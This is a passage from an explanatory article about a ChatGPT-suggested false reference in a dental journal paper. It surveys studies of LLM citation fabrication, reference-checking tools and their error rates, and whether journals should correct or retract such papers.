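The Schleider reference probably comes from Linardon, Jarman and colleagues' *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), the only mental-health experiment from that year that Naddaf and Quill cite. In June 2025, a month after the first consultation dates in the dental paper's reference list, the researchers told GPT-4o, one of the models then behind ChatGPT, to write six literature reviews. They requested a general overview and a review of digital treatments for each of three conditions: major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder.

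The reviews contained 176 references. The researchers searched for each one in Google Scholar and other databases, and finally checked the journal issue where it should have appeared. Thirty-five references (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 (45.4%) had at least one wrong detail. The researchers counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched an existing publication, so they would probably have classified the entry naming Cabanac as real but with errors.

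The DOI was wrong in 37.8% of the real references that had one. Volume, issue and page numbers were wrong in 28% to 30%. The journal was wrong in only 15.2%, and the author list in 14.9%.

A search for the preprint's main title finds it even without the subtitle, but a single wrong character in a DOI almost always produces a code that belongs to another work or to none. The start of a DOI is fairly easy to predict because it identifies the publisher and often the journal, but the rest may be little more than a serial number. The DOI of Cabanac's preprint ends in nine digits. The first four give the year and month, and the last five depend on the order of submission, so knowing that the preprint is about tortured phrases doesn't help to predict them. If a model wrote those five digits one at a time, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only 59% of the time.

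Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references, 21 led to real but unrelated papers and 12 didn't work. The faulty DOI in entry 11 could be of either kind.

The model also fabricated references more often on less well-known subjects. It fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, two conditions that researchers have studied much less. The rate reached 46% for digital treatments of binge eating disorder. Linardon and colleagues suggest that the model had less text to learn from on these subjects. The samples are small, though, and the one on digital treatments had only 24 references.

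### How *Nature* could have got into the entry

Unlike the Schleider reference, entry 11 has authors, a year and a main title that all belong to one real work, so the main thing to explain is the journal. The confusion may come from Holly Else's news story about the preprint, printed in Nature on 19 August 2021 (volume 596, pages 328–329). The story's headline and the preprint's title both begin with "Tortured phrases".

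Other pages put the same names close together. *Bizarre phrases betray fake research papers*, a Physics World column from 13 August (Johnston, 2021), mentions *Nature*, Else, Cabanac and tortured phrases within a few lines. Cabanac's publication list on the Problematic Paper Screener website puts the preprint and the news story side by side. A model trained on many passages like these would learn to associate the preprint with *Nature*. That association could have outweighed the correct answer when the model generated the journal name.

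This is an inference, because nobody has published the ChatGPT session. The mix-up could also have happened during a live web search, if ChatGPT found Else's story or a page about it and merged its details with those of the preprint. Nothing published shows whether web search was on when ChatGPT suggested the reference.

Else's news story makes the error easier to understand, but the model might also have produced *Nature* without it. *Nature* is one of the most frequently cited journals, so its name is a likely continuation for many references. Xu and colleagues list prestigious venue names among the usual ingredients of false references, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that hallucinated references tend to credit established scholars.

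A similar error appeared in a machine-learning textbook that Springer Nature published in April 2025 and retracted in July. According to *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026), one of the textbook's references listed a researcher's paper as published in a well-known engineering journal. The researcher had a related unpublished preprint but had never published in that journal. The textbook's author did not admit to using AI, so the cause of that error is also unproven.

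Rao and Callison-Burch found models making the opposite error, naming a preprint server for a paper that had appeared at a conference. This error was common among the 94 references, out of 2,793, that had the wrong journal or conference. Their sample came entirely from journals and conferences, so they could not measure how often a model names a journal for a preprint that no journal ever published.

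### How far newer models have improved

In 2023, *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles* reported that 159 of the 162 journal articles cited by GPT-3.5 (98.1%) were fake, compared with 53 of 257 (20.6%) for GPT-4. Two years later, GPT-4o's rate was about the same as GPT-4's, at 19.9%, although it was tested on different topics.

Three tests from 2026 give a more recent picture:

- Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it.
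- Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked 350 questions about orthopaedic treatment, with web search available. ChatGPT decided whether to use it.
- Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 published papers and asked for the remaining details. The models only had to complete a reference, without choosing a source.

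| Test | Models | Fabricated references | References with every checked detail correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 19.9% | 43.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models released in 2026, no web search | 35.3% | 31.8% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, web search available | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with web search | No figure per reference | 50.9% |

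The high fabrication rate in Topaz and colleagues' test doesn't mean models got worse in 2026. Their models couldn't search, and 50 of the 69 passages had already carried a fabricated reference in print, so the passages may have been unusually difficult. Researchers in each study also counted different details. Even so, ChatGPT-5 with search available invented far fewer works than GPT-4o, but the share of completely correct references rose only from 44% to about half.

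The newest systems in these tests were even better at naming real works. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues had five search tools look for articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern (*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, 2026). The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and every article they named was real. The prompt required evidence that the phrase appeared in each article, which probably helped. Two of the search reports still gave the wrong titles for real articles. A sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, listed a nonexistent article with an unrelated paper's DOI. The researchers had excluded NotebookLM's search from the scores because it used their own published dataset.

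Models can still invent references when asked for long lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology test, found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place and nine of them on a single emerging topic. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that all ten models tested invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent" works than when it asked for "seminal" ones. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, compared with 48.8% for the older Haiku 3.5.

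A model that searches the web may not copy what it finds. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten search-enabled systems gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old webpages, so they had probably never existed. For four OpenAI models, every dead address lacked an archived copy, as one would expect if the models had composed the addresses themselves, since real pages that disappeared would often have left a copy. A DOI is also an exact string, and a model can make one up in the same way.

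Other errors are common. In Bernstein and colleagues' test, 37.3% of the references had a wrong PubMed identifier, the number that the US medical database PubMed gives to each article. Some were off by a digit or two, and others belonged to a different article in the same journal. Titles were wrong in 30.7% of cases, often because ChatGPT had cut them short or blended the titles of similar studies. Only 28 of the 350 answers had completely correct references.

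Language models have particular trouble citing recent papers. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 90.0% of the DOIs were correct for popular papers but only 52.2% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models almost always searched for the recent ones. Topaz and colleagues found that models without search often gave the right first author but invented the co-authors. Even when the title was real and the identifier worked, only 51.7% of references had a correct author list.

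By that measure, entry 11 is unusual, because it has all three authors right and the journal wrong. When Topaz and colleagues' models gave a real title, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time if they also gave a working identifier, but only 67.7% of the time if they gave no identifier that led to the paper. Entry 11 resembles the second group. Once a model has written "Nature", the most likely DOI is one that looks like a *Nature* DOI, so the wrong journal could easily have led to the wrong DOI.

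Some models now refuse to answer when they have nothing reliable to offer, which would have served the dental team better than entry 11. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses and fabricated one in only 10.2%. Of the responses that contained a reference, 21.3% were fabricated.

### Reformatting, translation and human error

A chatbot can also introduce errors into a correct reference. Naddaf and Quill warn that authors who use an LLM to format a reference list may not notice that it has rephrased entries, changed DOIs or added new references. The model writes out the whole list again, so it can get any detail wrong.

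Fiorillo describes an article on wildlife disease policy that the journal *Environment and Planning E* published in March 2024. Readers found several references to works that didn't exist, including one dated 2026. The lead author had taken accurate references from a master's thesis and, without the co-authors' knowledge, used ChatGPT to format and "update" them. ChatGPT replaced some with false ones. Translation software can cause similar errors. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had shown exactly where in their work such a tool had introduced the errors.

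Something like this could have happened to the dental paper even if ChatGPT's original suggestion was correct. A reference to a preprint has no journal, volume or page numbers, and a model rewriting the list in the *International Dental Journal*'s style might have filled the gap with *Nature*. Duane said that the corrupted entry originated from an LLM suggestion, which points to an error at the start but doesn't rule out one during formatting.

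A person could also have made this mistake without AI. Somebody who read Else's story, followed it to the preprint and took notes on both might easily have written *Nature* beside the wrong title. Morley attributes some bad DOIs to typing errors and others to faulty text recognition in scanned documents, and notes that DOIs sometimes become obsolete when a publication changes hands. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, found that most suspicious references were mismatched metadata, valid variants or ordinary mistakes rather than hallucinations.

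Without Duane's statement, human error would be a reasonable explanation for entry 11. The faulty DOI could help show whether a person or a language model made the error. If it leads to Else's news story, that would be strong evidence that the two works were confused, but not of who or what confused them. If it begins like a *Nature* DOI and leads nowhere, a language model is the more likely source, because people usually copy DOIs and have little reason to make one up.

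## Which checks would have caught it before publication?

A few minutes of checking by hand would probably have exposed the error in entry 11, however *Nature* came to be listed there. The table shows the known or predicted result of each check. The two known results are that the DOI didn't lead to the preprint and that *Nature* never published the article.

| Check | Likely result for entry 11 | Would it have caught the error? |
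|---|---|---|
| Open the DOI | An error page or a different publication | Yes, if the checker read the page that loaded |
| Compare the DOI's registered metadata with the entry | No record, or a record with a different title and authors | Yes |
| Search for the title | The real preprint, by the right three authors | Probably not |
| Search *Nature*'s archive | No such article, but probably Else's news story | Yes |
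| Read the source beside the sentence that cites it | An arXiv preprint with no evidence for the sentence | Yes, and it would also have shown that the source was unsuitable |

Testing only whether a DOI works misses most false references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a collection of 2,526 genuine and false references covering 14 kinds of error. In its main test, a program that only looked up DOIs caught 21.8% of the false references. One kind of error, a real preprint cited with an invented journal or conference, closely resembles entry 11. The program caught none of these because their DOIs led to the real preprints. Entry 11 also had a wrong DOI, so the program would have caught it if that DOI did not work.

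If the DOI instead leads to a different work, comparing its registered metadata with the entry would reveal the mismatch. An unrelated paper would differ in almost every detail. A hurried reader might mistake Else's news story for the cited work, but it has a different author. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, looks for such mismatches in published papers. Naddaf and Quill report that he has found more than 500 papers with dead or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and posted them on PubPeer.

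The title search is the check most likely to have let entry 11 through, because it finds the real preprint and a checker may stop there. When *Nature*'s reporters checked suspicious references for their feature, they searched the journal's archive only if a web search found nothing.

Software can be stricter about titles than people are. CheckIfExist, a free web tool, looks up references in three scholarly databases: Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, gives its formula for comparing two titles:

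similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other) / (length of the longer title)

The preprint's main title and subtitle each have 52 letters, not counting spaces and punctuation. Adding the missing subtitle takes 52 changes, so the similarity is 1 − 52/104, or 50%. CheckIfExist could report a poor match because of the subtitle, which hardly matters. If a database stores only the main title, the title, authors and year would all match. The tool can average those three scores with one for the journal, and a completely different journal name would reduce the average to 75%. An entry needs more than 80% to count as verified, and the penalty for a wrong journal would cancel out any bonus for authors found in several databases. CheckIfExist would probably have flagged entry 11 in either case, but Abbonato posted the tool's description on 27 January 2026,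 over three weeks after the dental paper came out.

Searching the journal itself is more direct. Morley says the most effective way to disprove a reference is to check the journal's page for the stated volume and issue, but warns about translations and less accessible journals. Neither problem applies to *Nature*, which publishes in English and has a searchable website.

Of the five checks, reading the source takes the longest but finds the most errors. Only that check could have shown that the preprint doesn't support the sentence citing it. Once the journal replaced *Nature* with the preprint's real details, the entry would pass the other four.

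Better search tools don't solve that problem either. Tay tested 100 references from dedicated academic search tools, which retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each one. The tools almost never invented a reference, but they sometimes cited real papers for claims those papers don't support.

### Authors, reviewers and editors

Duane and colleagues could have done all five checks. They also had the best reason to, because they knew that ChatGPT had suggested references, which the reviewers probably didn't know.

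Reviewers don't usually read a paper to look for false references. In *Integrity under pressure*, an editorial in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Joubert and Riedlinger write that peer review is "not designed to function as a forensic audit of reference lists". Their journal still asks reviewers to consider whether references are accurate and support the argument, and its staff verify references during editing and production.

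Evidence from a large AI conference suggests that peer reviewers miss many hallucinated references. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and found 50 with at least one obvious hallucinated reference. Three to five experts had already reviewed each paper, and most of them had missed the problem. The researchers work for GPTZero, which makes the detection tool they used, but they published an example from each paper so that others could check.

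Those reviewers were at least reading references from their own field. *Tortured phrases* is about computer science and scientific fraud, so reviewers for a dental journal might never have heard of it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of computational-linguistics papers, describes spotting hallucinated references by hand as nearly infeasible outside one's expertise. That is true of spotting them by eye, but a reviewer can look up a title in *Nature* without knowing the subject.

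Even a paper with a much worse reference list can be published. Retraction Watch describes a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, in which 12 of the 14 references didn't exist. A reader discovered this by searching for every entry.

Some editors now check references themselves. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, uses the plagiarism detector iThenticate to compare submitted references with published bibliographies, then checks unusual or partial matches by hand. She told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. This method might have caught entry 11, since other papers cite the preprint with the same authors and title but without *Nature*.

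### What publishing software does with a DOI

Elsevier told Naddaf and Quill that it checks references during screening and editing, as did the other four publishers in their analysis. Searches found no public account of what Elsevier's production system does when a DOI supplied by an author doesn't match the rest of the reference. It is therefore unclear whether Elsevier's software missed the problem in entry 11 or produced a warning that somebody dismissed.

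Publishers can check references with eXtyles, a manuscript-editing program made by Inera. According to Inera, the program splits a reference into its parts and searches Crossref for the first author's surname, article title, journal, volume, first page and year. It leaves the DOI that the author supplied out of this search, then compares it with the DOI that the search returns.

For entry 11, that search would combine Cabanac's name and title with the wrong journal. It might well find nothing, but that wouldn't necessarily alarm a copy editor, because genuine references often go unmatched. According to Inera's *Crossref Reference Checking & Correction*, publishers usually set the program to accept approximate matches, and it then warns the editor that the reference and the Crossref record differ. Approximate matches are occasionally wrong.

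A wrong match could make a false reference look better. Inera explains that eXtyles, in its usual mode, adds missing details such as volume and page numbers, and comments on differences in names and titles but doesn't change what the author wrote. It can also insert the DOI it finds as a link. If a program like this matched entry 11 to Else's news story, and the editor ignored the warning, the entry could gain a working DOI for the wrong article.

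Software that matches references to DOIs, such as eXtyles, could also have introduced the faulty DOI. The National Library of Medicine's copy shows no DOI for entry 11, so the publisher may have added the one that Naddaf and Quill mention. In that case, the authors and reviewers might never have seen it, and only production staff, or the authors when reading proofs, could have tested it before publication. Nothing published shows that Elsevier uses eXtyles or that its own software made such a match.

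Publishers have started to add earlier checks. Frontiers screens manuscripts at submission with its own AI tool, which finds possible reference problems in about 5% of them. Frontiers' head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that some flagged references turn out to be fine.

### How GPTZero screened ICLR submissions

The largest documented screening before publication took place at ICLR 2026. GPTZero's tool searches scholarly databases and the web for each cited work. According to Naddaf and Quill, it screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, or about 1.3%, for people to check. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references.

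*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that the system had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose titles authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, checked the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people reviewed each affected paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

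The conference declined to tell *Nature* how many papers it rejected for this reason. It rejected 779 submissions without full review for violations of all kinds, so at least a fifth of the roughly 1,000 flagged manuscripts were not rejected that way. Some of those had real references, and authors may have withdrawn others before a decision.

It is hard to predict whether GPTZero would have flagged entry 11. Naddaf and Quill write that it flagged titles that match no known publication, broken DOIs, and authors with no connection to the work. Entry 11 has a real title and the right authors, so the result might have depended on the DOI. ICLR also acted against "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", and its chairs would have had to decide whether wrongly citing the work as published in *Nature* was egregious.

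The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference checked even later. According to its statement on desk rejections, it ran an automated check on the final versions of papers accepted for 2026 and found references to works that don't exist in over 100 of them, although reviewers had already caught many such references in other submissions.

### How often the tools are wrong

Abbonato's paper on CheckIfExist doesn't report an accuracy test, but Badalova and Mayr tested it and four other free tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). They used 104 references from three documents, and had checked by hand that 33 were problematic and 71 were sound.

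| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

CheckIfExist missed only two of the 33 problematic references, but it flagged nearly half of the sound ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about ten of the dental paper's other 22 references if they were all sound. The sample is small, and 26 of the problematic references came from one document, so the rates could be quite different elsewhere.

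The tools also check different details. Badalova and Mayr list the title, authors, DOI and arXiv number among the details that Hallucinator matches, but they don't list the journal, so it might accept entry 11 if the manuscript had no DOI. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool with an intermediate verdict for partial matches, which would suit entry 11. The tool labelled 66 of the 100 hallucinated NeurIPS references as likely hallucinated and 28 as partial matches, and missed six. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises tools that give only a yes-or-no answer, because some references need correcting and others are a reason to reject a paper.

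*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with GPTZero's tool and several language models on 467 false and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts and scholarly records. The system checks a reference's title, authors, identifier, venue and year, scores each as 1 or 0, and multiplies the scores, so one failure is enough to label the reference fake. The rules permit some differences in venue between a preprint and its published version, so they might allow *Nature* as the venue, but a wrong DOI in the manuscript would still get the reference labelled fake.

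| System | False references caught (of 467) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 | 1,379 |
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 |

Shi and colleagues found that GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of genuine references. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 300,000 of ICLR's 700,000 references, but it flagged 9,000. The conference may have used a different version or asked for only the most serious problems, so the benchmark figure can't be applied to that screening. Shi and colleagues also designed both the test and the winning system, which is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the comparison.

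Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when false references are rare. If *p* is the share of references that are false, *d* the share of false ones that a tool catches, and *f* the share of genuine ones that it wrongly flags, then the chance that a flagged reference is really false is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic share of false references. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working without a search tool, caught 91.6% of false references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of genuine ones. Out of 1,000 references, it would catch 18 of the 20 false ones and also flag 158 genuine ones, so about one flag in ten would be correct. Among the independent tools they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of correct flags, about one in six, but it caught fewer than half of the false references.

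The same models differed widely on preprints with an invented journal or conference. Sonnet caught 93% of the roughly 30 examples in the test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 10%. If an editor had checked the dental paper with one of these models, it could have either flagged or missed entry 11.

### bibCheck and the Problematic Paper Screener

Cabanac helped to develop another checking tool, bibCheck, with the French research agency CNRS, which offers it free to its scientists. Anki and Gaillard (2025), in *Extraire de l'information dans la littérature scientifique avec TDM Factory*, explain that it searches for a reference in Crossref and uses the Problematic Paper Screener to see whether the cited paper has been retracted. It returns one of four results:

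- "found", if the reference is in Crossref and valid
- "retracted", if it is in Crossref but the screener lists it as retracted
- "not_found", if it isn't in Crossref but doesn't look AI-generated
- "to_be_verified", if it isn't in Crossref and looks AI-generated

Abbonato notes that Crossref may lack preprints, so bibCheck would probably have marked entry 11 "to_be_verified" or "not_found". The difference matters because many valid references also come back as "not_found", while "to_be_verified" means the author should look again. A loose match with Else's news story could also have produced "found". Anki and Gaillard describe the tool as preventive, for use before a bad reference spreads.

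The Problematic Paper Screener would almost certainly have passed entry 11. Episciences, a French platform for scholarly journals, adopted the screener in July 2026 and now runs it automatically on new submissions to all its journals. Magron reports in *Episciences Adopts Problematic Paper Screener as a Tool for Verifying Bibliographic References* that a first check of nearly 170,000 references from existing manuscripts found 226 that the screener lists. Most were in its "Feet of clay" category, which covers valid articles whose own reference lists contain problems.

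That is about one reference in 750, but it isn't a hallucination rate, because the screener only recognises real papers already on its list. Cabanac's preprint is legitimate, so a reference to it should not raise an alarm, even if it names the wrong journal.

### Why people still have to check

Many false alarms start before a tool searches for a reference, when it extracts the references from a document and separates the authors, title and journal, which journals format in many ways. Shi and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter: GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 genuine references taken from clean bibliographic records, but nearly half of the genuine references from real manuscripts and scholarly records.

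Missing DOIs also make references harder to check. In *Limitation in article references*, a discussion on Crossref's forum, a user asks about a reference that can't be linked automatically because it has an author, year, journal, volume and page but no DOI. The reply is that references don't have to include one. Without a DOI, a tool has to rely on the other details, any of which may contain an ordinary mistake. Jeremiah (2026), in *Broken citation or academic misconduct*, advises editors and reviewers to consider errors by people, software and publishing platforms before they suspect misconduct.

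Databases also have gaps. Crossref may lack regional journals, older publications and preprints, so a real article can be missing from one database and present in another. Kim and colleagues wrongly flagged 73% of genuine references when they flagged any reference missing from at least one database, but 5% when they flagged only those missing from every database. An article in a small regional journal may still be missing from all of them, and then somebody has to find the journal's website or ask a librarian.

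The dental paper had 23 references, so one of its authors could have looked up each of them in an afternoon. A conference whose papers contain 700,000 references needs software to decide which ones people should look at.

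## Was a correction enough?

A correction was probably the right kind of response to entry 11, because the study's results don't depend on that reference. It is harder to judge whether this correction was good enough, because that depends on what the notice told readers about ChatGPT and whether anyone checked the rest of the reference list, and neither is publicly known.

The journal had three main options. A correction fixes an error in a paper without withdrawing it. An expression of concern is usually a temporary warning while an investigation continues. A retraction means readers should not rely on the paper at all, although the text normally stays online, marked as retracted. Researchers and editors disagree about which of these is appropriate for a hallucinated reference.

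### Arguments for a warning or a retraction

Cabanac thinks a paper with hallucinated references doesn't belong in the literature. He told Naddaf and Quill that it is "like a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He wants the publisher to promptly issue an expression of concern, then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

Entry 11 turned out to be one of the paper's less important references. But nobody could have known that in January without examining the paper, which is a good reason to publish a warning first. A warning would have covered the four to twelve weeks between Cabanac's PubPeer comment and the correction. During that time, a dentist who downloaded the paper would have seen no sign of a problem unless they also checked PubPeer. As far as anyone knows, the journal issued the correction without publishing a warning first. A correction is one of the two outcomes that Cabanac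 accepts.

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). They reason that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for everything in the paper, and that other authors might check their references more carefully if they saw papers retracted. Under this rule, the journal would have to retract the dental paper, even though its results are sound without entry 11.

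The deterrence argument conflicts with the guidelines that most editors consult. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and errors, writes in its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) that retraction exists to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Automatic retraction could also discourage honesty. If Duane's admission about ChatGPT had led to retraction, the next team with a false citation would have a good reason to blame a typing error instead.

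One commenter on Retraction Watch's article argued that a fabricated reference proves that the authors didn't read what they cited, so nothing else in the paper deserves trust. This argument has some force against the dental paper, because the preprint doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Somebody who had read the preprint closely would probably not have cited it there. But another commenter replied that authors have long cited real papers for claims those papers don't support, often after reading only the abstract, and asked whether journals should retract every paper that does this. If not, a hallucinated reference justifies retraction only when there is some further fault.

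### Arguments for a correction

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal must at least publish a correction, even when the false reference doesn't affect the findings and the authors have disclosed their use of AI. The dental journal met this standard by publishing a correction instead of quietly changing the online text.

In a paper published in March 2026, Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik also proposed classifying references to non-existent work as misconduct if the references serve as data that directly support the findings of a review or a bibliometric study (a statistical study of publications). If a review combines ten trials of a toothpaste and three of them don't exist, its author has invented three results, just as a laboratory scientist might invent measurements.

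Entry 11 falls far short of this, because it supports only a passing remark in the introduction and the dental paper isn't a review. The problem would have been more serious if entry 1, the source of the spreadsheet and the invented practice, didn't exist. Readers would then have no way to trace the figures against which Duane and colleagues judged ChatGPT.

Resnik applies a similar test to retraction. He told Retraction Watch that it depends on how the reference supports the results. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit of biomedical papers that prompted Bauchner and Rivara's commentary, agrees. In one paper in the audit, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated, and Topaz would retract such a paper if those references were central to its conclusions. For one or two incidental references, he thinks "correction and transparency" would be more proportionate. In the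 audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

The dental journal clearly met the first half of Topaz's standard, but it is uncertain whether it met the second. Duane explained ChatGPT's role to *Nature*, but a dentist who reads only the dental journal may never see that explanation.

Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher will correct a paper if its authors can document where the errors arose and show that the rest is reliable. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

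Duane's team would have met the first condition only in part. He identified the source of the error, but nobody has published the ChatGPT session, a draft or any other document that would confirm his account. The evidence on the second condition is mixed, because the study's arithmetic is correct but several other references are faulty or weak. Graf's approach would therefore justify a correction only after somebody had checked all 23 references.

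None of these arguments requires a finding of misconduct against Duane and colleagues. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred. No published evidence contradicts Duane's account that the error was inadvertent, so carelessness is a fairer description than misconduct. Several researchers told Naddaf and Quill that failing to verify AI output could show a lack of scientific rigour.

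### What the guidelines recommend

COPE published its current retraction guidelines on 4 September 2025, four months before the dental paper came out. The guidelines reserve retraction for articles so seriously flawed that readers can't rely on the findings, whether through misconduct or honest error. Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, turned them into an unofficial decision chart for Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. In her chart, a correction is suitable for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and has no connection with misconduct, which is the case for entry 11.

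COPE's guidelines recommend retracting papers that involve misrepresentation, and their examples include "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The original dental paper didn't tell readers that ChatGPT had helped to find references, so an editor reading the guidelines literally could still have retracted it for that alone.

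That reading seems too harsh. The other examples in the passage are deception, fraud and false identities, which would mislead readers about where the research came from or who did it. Duane and colleagues named ChatGPT in their title and described their three prompts in detail. They left out a separate use of the chatbot, in a part of the work that didn't affect the results. A correction could have disclosed that use.

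COPE's advice on timing is close to Cabanac's but less strict. COPE advises editors to publish an expression of concern when a credible problem will take "some time (eg several months)" to resolve, or when there is too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction. The dental journal corrected the paper at most twelve weeks after the complaint, so it could reasonably have decided that no warning was necessary. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has helped to expose many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that COPE's timing for retraction notices is too vague. He wants journals to publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit.

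The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations for medical journals and refers editors to COPE for the details of retraction. The list of misconduct in its *Scientific Misconduct* section includes fabricated data, falsified data, plagiarism and the purposeful failure to disclose relationships and activities. A faulty reference in an introduction isn't on the list, although the committee says the list is incomplete. The section also refers readers to the committee's rules on AI, which are more relevant to the dental paper.

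### Did the authors have to declare their use of ChatGPT?

The authors probably needed to disclose their use of ChatGPT. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* recommends that journals require authors to disclose any use of chatbots "in the production of submitted work", which includes asking ChatGPT for references and printing one of its suggestions. Authors should describe the use in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. They should also review what the AI produces, because it can be wrong or incomplete.

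According to ICMJE (2026), the committee added this section on AI in January 2026, the month the dental paper was published, so Duane and colleagues must have submitted their manuscript earlier. But the new section refers back to an existing part of the recommendations for the duty to disclose, and the committee doesn't list that part among its January changes. If the journal followed the recommendations, the authors would therefore have had a similar duty in 2025.

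Elsevier, the journal's publisher, asks authors who use generative AI to prepare a manuscript to add a statement naming the tool and their reason for using it. This rule exempts basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references. Duane's team used ChatGPT to find possible sources, which goes well beyond checking references. He says the faulty entry got into the paper during drafting.

The National Library of Medicine's copy of the original paper has no separate declaration of AI use. The authors may have told the editor more in the cover letter, which isn't public. A one-sentence declaration would have been enough: "We used ChatGPT to suggest possible references and checked each suggestion against the publisher's website." Writing it might also have reminded someone to check the references.

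ICMJE says that failing to disclose AI use "may require corrective action" and may count as misconduct in some circumstances, but it doesn't specify which. For one reference that doesn't affect the results, adding the missing statement in the correction would be a sensible remedy. An author who had ChatGPT write most of a paper and hid it would deserve a more serious response.

Some journals have become stricter since then. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises new rules from *JAMA* that prohibit authors from generating references with AI. Under such a rule, Duane's team could not have solved the problem by declaring the use of AI. The ban is hard to enforce because an accurate reference suggested by a chatbot looks the same in print as one from a library database.

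### Similar cases

Other investigators of bad papers have also been named in false references. In November 2025, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article criticising PubPeer. One of its references credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 article in *Nature* that doesn't exist. Another credited a non-existent article to Elisabeth Bik, who is known for finding problems in published research. Retraction Watch reported the case in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025).

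The table compares the dental paper with this case and two others: the *Disability Studies Quarterly* article that falsely cited Sarah Richardson, and the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* paper with 12 non-existent references. Details of those two come from *Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) and Retraction Watch.

| Journal | Who noticed | Scale | Explanation | Outcome to date |
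|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Dental Journal* | Cabanac, after a Google Scholar alert | 1 of 23 references reported | ChatGPT suggested it and the team added it inadvertently | Correction in March 2026 |
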